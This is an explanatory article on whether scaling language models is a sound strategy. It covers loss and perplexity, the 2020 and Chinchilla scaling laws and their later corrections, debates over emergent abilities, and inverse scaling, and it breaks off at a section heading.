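# Whether scaling language models is a sound research strategy, and the case for pausing or slowing it

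## What is scaling, and what do people disagree about?

A language model is a computer program that uses the words so far in a text to assign a probability to each word that could come next. By repeatedly choosing from those probabilities, it can produce an answer, an essay or a piece of code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Scaling means improving these models by making them larger, training them on more text and using more computing power for the training. It has been the main way AI companies make better models since about 2020.

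People disagree about whether scaling is a sound strategy. Some researchers doubt that larger models will keep getting better. Others think the money would be better spent elsewhere, and some expect scaling to work and want to slow it down for that reason. These are separate disagreements, but people who argue about "scaling" often switch between them. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how training works and what developers measure.

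### How training works

Training text first goes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; common words usually get a token to themselves and rare ones get several. Developers count training text in tokens, though the unit is less fixed than it looks, because each developer can cut text up differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Motif Technologies, puts the training text at about 12.5 trillion tokens by the company's own tokenizer. By any of the other tokenizers in its comparison, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion. (That is an estimate from English, Korean and mathematical text; nobody re-cut the whole collection.)

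The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that turns the tokens so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they start as random values. In pretraining, the first and usually the broadest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The model makes trillions of these predictions over a whole run. Developers can use so much text because it already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

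A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training teaches it to be helpful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes successful attempts more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, a second program can often check the result automatically. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets it apply that knowledge.

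The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes both stages for one large Chinese model. The team pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, then post-trained it in several rounds, using many machine-generated practice tasks and reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Developers can scale post-training too. The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe with sustained "log-linear" improvement, which means that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to performance.

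Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3×10²³ FLOP.

Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. It has become more important since 2024, when OpenAI released the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can use more or less compute on the same question. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi brand, announced its model Kimi K3 with "thinking effort" set to the maximum by default and promised lower settings later (Kimi, 2026). So "scaling" can refer to parameters, data, pretraining compute,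 reinforcement learning or inference compute, and two people who disagree about whether it has stopped working may be talking about different kinds.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of a pretrained model is its loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing the same for every token in a text and averaging the results gives the loss. In symbols, for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

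loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Suppose a passage has three tokens to predict, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. The loss is their average, about 0.77. Most of it comes from the token with a probability of 0.25. Confident mistakes increase the loss much more. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.01, its term would have been 4.6.

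Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is more intuitive. Here it is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. One that guessed blindly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5 and a perplexity of 100,000. Some authors call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

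Loss and perplexity depend on the text and the tokenizer as well as the model. The text matters because computer code, legal prose and poetry are not equally predictable, and developers measure both numbers on text that they held back from training. The tokenizer matters because it determines how many tokens the loss is averaged over. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, which is 0.1. If another model's tokenizer had cut the same passage into two tokens, and that model had also given the whole passage a probability of 0.1, its loss would have been 1.15 and its perplexity 3.16. The second model would look much worse even though it predicted the passage equally well. To compare the models fairly, one can divide the total loss for the passage by something that does not change with the tokenizer, such as the number of characters or bytes.

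### How large the models have become

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, GPT-3 worked in much the same way but had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Within roughly a year, the number of parameters had grown about 117-fold and the amount of text about 14-fold.

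Parameter counts have grown more slowly since then and become harder to interpret. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are unused at any given step. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which by Kimi's account made it the first open model of that size, but it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. NVIDIA's page for the model lists 104 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 therefore has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total but uses fewer for each token than GPT-3 did.

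| Model | Year | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 35 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The makers of these models have published the figures. Anyone can check those for Kimi K3, since Moonshot AI put the full set of parameters online on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the size of their leading models. Elon Musk, unlike other owners of closed models, does give figures, but they do not rise steadily. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that the model underlying Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters.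 That is about half the size of the earlier Grok 3 and Grok 4, going by *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The same article reports that Musk said in April 2026 that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. As of early December, neither had been released as the long-promised Grok 5.

Training compute is a steadier measure of the growth because it reflects the amount of data as well as the model's size. By the rule of thumb above, counting only active parameters, Kimi K2 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly ten times as much as GPT-3. It uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token, but it was trained on some fifty times as many tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since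 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. More chips, better chips and longer training runs all contributed, and the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3 five years earlier.

### Four claims about scaling

When people defend or attack scaling, they may have any of these claims in mind:

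1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and training compute grow.
2. A lower loss brings abilities that people find useful.
3. Scale is the best use of the next unit of research effort.
4. It is wise to keep scaling now.

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale is about a measured number. It implies that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small training runs and predict the loss of a much larger model before anyone builds it. A forecast that missed badly would count against the claim. A chart of loss over time is weaker evidence than it looks, because better data and methods also lower loss. Raschka discusses an OpenAI chart that shows the loss of successive models on computer code by date, and would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which is the relationship the claim describes.

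Loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, a program runs or a plan works. To learn whether models with a lower loss are more useful, researchers have to test them on downstream tasks, the things people actually want done. Raschka also distinguishes loss from performance on these tasks, but remarks on how well the two still go together. The link could hold on average but fail for a particular skill, or an ability could seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The researchers in the 2021 discussion were talking about this link when they found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several of them expected much larger models to keep improving. The bolder scaling hypothesis is that enlarging simple models and giving them more data and compute is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general abilities.

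Even if the scaling hypothesis is true, scaling may not be the *best* use of effort. The alternatives include cleaner data, new network designs, more work on post-training, and research into why models behave as they do. Someone might be sure that a tenfold increase in compute will help and still think that a team with a fixed budget would gain more from a better method. The answer may also differ between a company that already owns a giant data centre and a university group that does not. Scaling takes staff as well as money, and one participant in the 2021 discussion compared large models to particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills to run. Developers scale their models and improve their methods at the same time, which makes it hard to compare the two. For example, Kimi K3 is almost three times the size of Kimi K2, and Kimi also credits changes in design, training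 and data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into performance.

Whether scaling is a sound research strategy depends on how much progress it produces per unit of effort compared with other strategies. Whether it is wise to keep scaling now depends instead on how that progress would benefit or harm everyone, including people who have no part in the decision, whether delay would make it more or less beneficial, and what competitors would do in the meantime. Measurements of loss or ability cannot settle this alone, because two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who should bear the harms.

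A person can consistently accept any of the other claims and reject this one. Someone who accepts only that loss falls predictably may see further scaling as an expensive way to get better at predicting words. Someone else may grant that lower loss brings real abilities but think cheaper methods would bring the same ones, and so see no reason to pay for larger models. A third person may accept every claim up to and including the one that nothing advances AI research as fast as scale, and conclude that developers should wait, because abilities would otherwise arrive before anyone knows how to test or control them. Many proposals to pause or pace AI development rest on reasoning like this, which gets stronger the better scaling works. Objections about who is harmed, such as those critics raised in 2021 over environmental damage, don't depend on scaling failing either.

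A scientist may also think that scaling is a poor use of research effort without thinking it unwise for companies to continue it at their own expense. Someone who accepts all four claims still needs a reason for the last one beyond the other three, such as that the benefits are large and people would die because of a delay, or that a developer who stopped would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

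## What do scaling laws predict, and how firm are they?

Most of the evidence that loss falls predictably with scale goes back to two sets of experiments, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and DeepMind researchers in 2022. Both teams found that loss fell smoothly, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Developers first followed OpenAI's advice, and several of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 turned out to be much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

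### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The researchers also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages and the amount of text the model processed between adjustments to its parameters. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

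Shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Model size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each followed a power law, which means that loss was proportional to the quantity raised to a fixed power:

- loss ∝ N^−0.076, for N parameters and ample data
- loss ∝ D^−0.095, for D tokens and a large enough model
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, for training compute C, well divided between the two

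The scaling laws are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. The compute line held across eight orders of magnitude, and the data line across little more than two.

The exponents are small. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Doubling the number of parameters cuts it by 5%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

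Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

### Are those good returns?

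In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people took these graphs for good news partly because of how they look. Both axes are logarithmic, and the graphs are cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner. On the compute graph, loss falls only from about 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of poor but predictable scaling. In his account, labs kept scaling because they had spent so little until then that they could afford to multiply their budgets by thousands, and because the potential returns might justify even that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours,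 Ord doubted that anyone could pay to halve the loss many more times.

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued, in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that language models faced severe diminishing returns to extra data. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the usual reply in the comments, which was that this was true and that people in the field should already have known it: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline and were using the power laws to design their models. Gwern wanted to know whether the disappointing models then in the news had fallen short of the predicted curve. A short note on Gwern's website, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, also distinguishes diminishing returns from returns that fall below the prediction.

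Ord and Gwern agree about the mathematics. All three laws above show diminishing returns in the mathematical sense, because each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues said so explicitly in their discussion. A report that AI has "hit diminishing returns" is therefore news only if models are doing worse than the laws predict, and checking that requires the losses of recent models.

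Gwern's answer doesn't refute Ord's point about price, since a forecast can be accurate even when what it predicts is expensive. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in the law is an abstract amount of work, and the practical cost of that work can change. Better chips and methods lower the cost, so progress continues as long as they offset the growing amount of work required.

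Halving the loss is a questionable measure, though. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't reach zero, and some of those halvings are impossible no matter how far models are scaled. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance above the lowest achievable loss would be more meaningful, but their power laws had no term for that lowest loss, whereas the DeepMind formula includes one.

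### Chinchilla and the worked calculation

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examines how large a model should be for a fixed amount of training compute. With compute fixed, doubling the number of parameters means halving the number of training tokens. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training text.

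For the first, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and looked up which one had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve. The third was to fit one formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", for example. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Each penalty shrinks as its quantity grows, but increasing one quantity can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a point, since even a model with unlimited parameters would still have the full B/D^β penalty.

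The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier and much larger model. Putting both into the formula gives the following (the last column is out by 0.001 because of rounding):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
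| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher had so many parameters that adding more would have reduced its loss very little, but training on so little text raised its loss substantially. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size increased loss by 0.031, while its additional training text reduced loss by 0.088.

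The real models came out in the same order. Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, against 7.75 for Gopher, and it also predicted every part of a large mixed collection of text better. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla was trained with a better algorithm and on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests where they worried less about this overlap, such as a large set of exam questions, on which Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

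By the first two methods, parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a lab with four times the compute should double both. At Chinchilla's scale, the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on 0.5.

### Why the two papers disagreed

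Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate during a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. A loss measured partway through a long schedule, while the learning rate is still high, is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop there, so short runs looked less effective than they were. This affected small budgets most and made the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

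Most of the 2020 models were also smaller, many with under 100 million parameters, and the line of best results bends slightly as models grow. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations directly at 10²¹ FLOP, their 2.8-billion-parameter model beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized according to the earlier recommendation.

Kaplan and colleagues also counted parameters differently. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trend looked cleaner without them. Embeddings make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis by Pearce and Song in which including embeddings raised the fitted exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

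Another reanalysis from 2024, by Porian and colleagues, produced a different list of causes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as the compute used by the network's last layer, the warm-up at the start of training, and a failure to tune the training settings separately for each model size. The list doesn't include the falling learning rate that Hoffmann and colleagues emphasised. Researchers therefore know several details that can produce the wrong exponent, but still disagree about which ones were responsible.

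The mistake made models more expensive to train and run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes very large models such as GPT-3 to the 2020 advice. The corrected Chinchilla formula below implies that a well-proportioned model of about 47 billion parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. It would also have been about a sixth of Gopher's size, and so much cheaper to run. Gwern guessed in the Econlib comments that if developers had kept to the 2020 advice, models would often have been something like ten times more expensive, and far fewer ordinary people would be using them.

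### The replication and later tests

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the third method, the fitted formula. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and set aside five outliers. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

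They found two errors. DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text penalty about 13% too large for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required more than 600,000 training runs to justify.

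Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, the predicted loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. The smaller model, Chinchilla, still has the lower loss, but by 0.026 instead of 0.057. Its two penalties are now nearly equal, at 0.082 for size and 0.075 for text, so shifting compute between them would barely reduce the loss, as expected of a well-proportioned model. The old constants exaggerated the text penalty and so implied that models should use 70 tokens per parameter. The correction strengthened the practical recommendation, since all three methods now agreed on it.

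It also changes how Ord's figure looks. Under the corrected formula, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) falls as C^−0.178 if a lab divides its compute well. Ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute, compared with Ord's million. Ord is still right that the total loss in the Chinchilla results falls more slowly than a power law, because the curve flattens as it approaches E. Which figure matters more depends on whether removing the last few hundredths of loss brings anything useful.

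Schaeffer and colleagues found that DeepMind's parameter counts didn't match the sizes of the networks it had described. A standard formula gave a different count from the published one for all 50 models in the table, by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model had a more serious effect, because it barely changes large models but can double the smallest. The exponent for model size then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to drift with compute. Leaving out embeddings is an error of roughly this type. The study suggests that the discrepancies in DeepMind's counts barely affect its estimate, but it reuses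 the 2022 training runs, so it doesn't test whether 20 is right for other data. Bi and colleagues, whose 2024 work Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for better text.

Kricheli and colleagues found a problem with applying the rule of 20 to every test model used to fit a scaling law. If all the models are trained at 20 tokens per parameter, size and text always grow together, and the lab can't tell which of them is lowering the loss. For example, if both exponents are 0.35, a formula with A = 480 and B = 1,000 and another with A = 655 and B = 500 give practically the same loss for every model in the series. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, the second predicts an avoidable loss 15% higher than the first. Developers need predictions at such ratios because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Kimi K2, for instance,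 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter.

The team trained about 1,900 models and found that varied ratios gave better predictions than fixed ones in 97.3% of comparisons. It also devised a test that detects the problem before training. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed the test, though most failed so narrowly that their results are still usable. DeepMind's 2022 design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. The team's models had only 5 to 77 million parameters, so the size of the benefit may differ for large models, but the underlying problem is algebraic and does not depend on model size.

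Scaling laws are hard to fit accurately. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reports systematic biases in the method of fixed compute budgets, even on noise-free simulated data. In *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, Li and colleagues surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law and most left out details needed to reproduce their results. None of this work casts doubt on the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, but the exact exponents and the best division of compute between model size and training text are less certain. The uncertainty about that division matters because Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, describes choosing it as the core purpose of a scaling law.

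### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or code, and because loss is an average over tokens, a large improvement on a few important ones can barely change it. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability, just as economic growth figures hide the particular inventions behind them.

The formula doesn't put a value on a lower loss either. A slightly better model could earn a company far more money, or no more. Ord allows in the Forethought essay that financial returns may grow quickly even while the technical measures improve slowly. Predictable loss has still helped labs raise money. The researcher Sam Bowman, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), called this predictability a powerful tool for driving investment, because a team can ask for many millions of dollars with reasonable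 confidence that the model will be worth having. The formula doesn't provide that confidence, which comes from experience with earlier models.

How far the curve extends is also uncertain. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the losses predicted by the 2020 law and the original Chinchilla formula. They nearly agree at 10²⁰ FLOP, with losses of 2.64 and 2.61, but at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, they give 1.22 and 1.78. Two formulas can fit the same small experiments almost equally well and still predict very different losses for a frontier model.

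Kaplan and colleagues expected their 2020 scaling laws to break down eventually. They calculated that the laws would contradict each other at around 9×10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because the amount of training text they recommended grew too slowly with compute to support the predicted loss. Developers have since used hundreds of times that much compute, but they trained on much more text than the paper recommended, so they haven't tested the prediction.

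A good theory of why the laws hold would help show where they stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory and listed that first among their caveats. Researchers have since proposed some. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, traces part of the loss to features interfering with one another, because a model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions. For now, though, the estimate of the lower limit E comes from fitting a curve to models whose losses were still well above it. Besiroglu and colleagues give the estimate a standard error of 0.03, which is a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and E, and that figure assumes that the formula has the right shape.

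## Does a lower loss make a model more able?

On average, models with a lower loss are more able, and the link is close among models built in the same way. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a large one trained on little. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell.

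The other four sets contained exam questions and mathematical word problems. On these, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. A researcher who had only the models above 2.2 would have concluded that a lower loss did not improve scores on these sets. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss accurately and still not know what it will be able to do.

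### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. The effect of some techniques also depended on scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only from about 10²³ FLOP, and one way of training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8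 billion parameters or fewer.

One example from Wei and colleagues shows the risk of giving up on scale too early. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame and proposed a different one. Google then beat chance with PaLM, which kept the same general design but had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues don't treat the scale needed for an ability as fixed, since better training data can lower it.

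If abilities arrive without warning, a developer can't rule out that the next model will have a dangerous one. Much of the interest in emergence comes from this worry, which is why it matters whether the jumps are real.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea began when Schaeffer noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with how he measured it.

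Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows what happens as p rises. (The loss column assumes that the model gives every correct token the same probability, p.)

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
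|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall steadily, but the score in the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes this worse, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will probably score zero on 200 questions and seem unable to do the task at all.

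Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. The probability a model gives to the right option may rise smoothly, but the model gets no credit until that option becomes the most probable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on arithmetic, using four versions of GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they went back to counting wrong answers but used many more questions, they found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the jumps reported there occurred under two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one for exact matches. That percentage is weaker evidence if the same two rules also score most of the tests. For a more direct check, they rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA, a Google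 model, had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in apparent ability on purpose. Image-recognition networks usually improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability all at once when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

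The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one wrong token makes other errors more likely. They also say that their results don't rule out real emergence, and other researchers have since found cases that the scoring doesn't explain. Du and colleagues rescored two of their exam sets with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point at a loss of 2.2 remained with both. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task, since it also depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong options.

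*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to do addition that differ only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into two separate groups, as if each model had either learned the skill or not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together. Both studies concern small models or narrow skills, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how many of the famous examples were real. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests trusting a claim of emergence more if it still holds when the metric, test questions and prompt are changed, and if someone can find the mechanism inside the model.

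A jump that comes from the scoring may still matter to users. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits, so the last column of the table is the relevant one for them. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise concede that the best metric depends on what people want. Their explanation does make such jumps somewhat less mysterious, because a developer who tracks accuracy per token could see one coming. Predicting a jump is harder in practice. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while the scores were flat, but this didn't tell them at what scale the scores would rise.

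### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A lower loss can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and the organisers tested them on several families of models, including some the entrants had no access to. They awarded 11 third prizes and no larger ones, because no task met the criteria for those.

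In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error. Small models usually copy the error, while larger ones more often correct it. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to answer a question that depends on the new value. In a third, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. The worked examples in the prompt are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost, and larger models then answer according to the final bet's outcome instead of its odds. People find the tasks easy, and human checkers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every one.

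McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- a preference for memorised text over the instructions in the prompt
- imitation of bad reasoning in the training text
- an easier task that resembles the real one
- correct but misleading examples in the prompt

The first two are side effects of predicting text well. Spelling errors are rare in published writing, so a model that "corrects" one is doing what pretraining rewards. These cases count against the view that a lower loss always helps, but they don't show that such failures are common, because people were offered prize money to find them.

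Many of the failures also turned out to be temporary. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) repeats the 11 tasks with PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much compute to train as the largest model in the contest. Performance got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved. The fall and rise probably occur because medium-sized models can do the easier, wrong task but can't yet ignore it. Putting one worked example in the prompt turned the other four performance curves upward or made them flat. A curve that turns upward may still end below where it started, though, and trends can also reverse in the other direction. On a task that tested whether models would ignore instructions planted in their input, performance improved with scale and then got worse.

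In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for the same effect in five standard benchmarks, giving 1,485 of their problems to 31 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. On 115 problems, or 7.7%, small models did better on average than large ones. The large models wrote longer answers, and Hakim suspected that the extra length led to mistakes. To test this, Hakim told three small and four large models to keep their answers short, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics. On the 115 problems, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

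Overall, the small models were still ahead. The ranking reversed on two of the five benchmarks, where the large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead and from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 ahead. These reversals rest on at most 24 problems, all of which Hakim had selected because large models did badly on them, so some of the recovery was likely due to chance. Two of the four "large" models also had fewer than 70 billion parameters, the study's cut-off. But if chance were the only cause, the small models should have lost about as much as the large ones gained, and they didn't. Some of the large models' failures seem to have come from habits that a short instruction could change, rather than from a lack of ability.

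### How often can developers predict a score?

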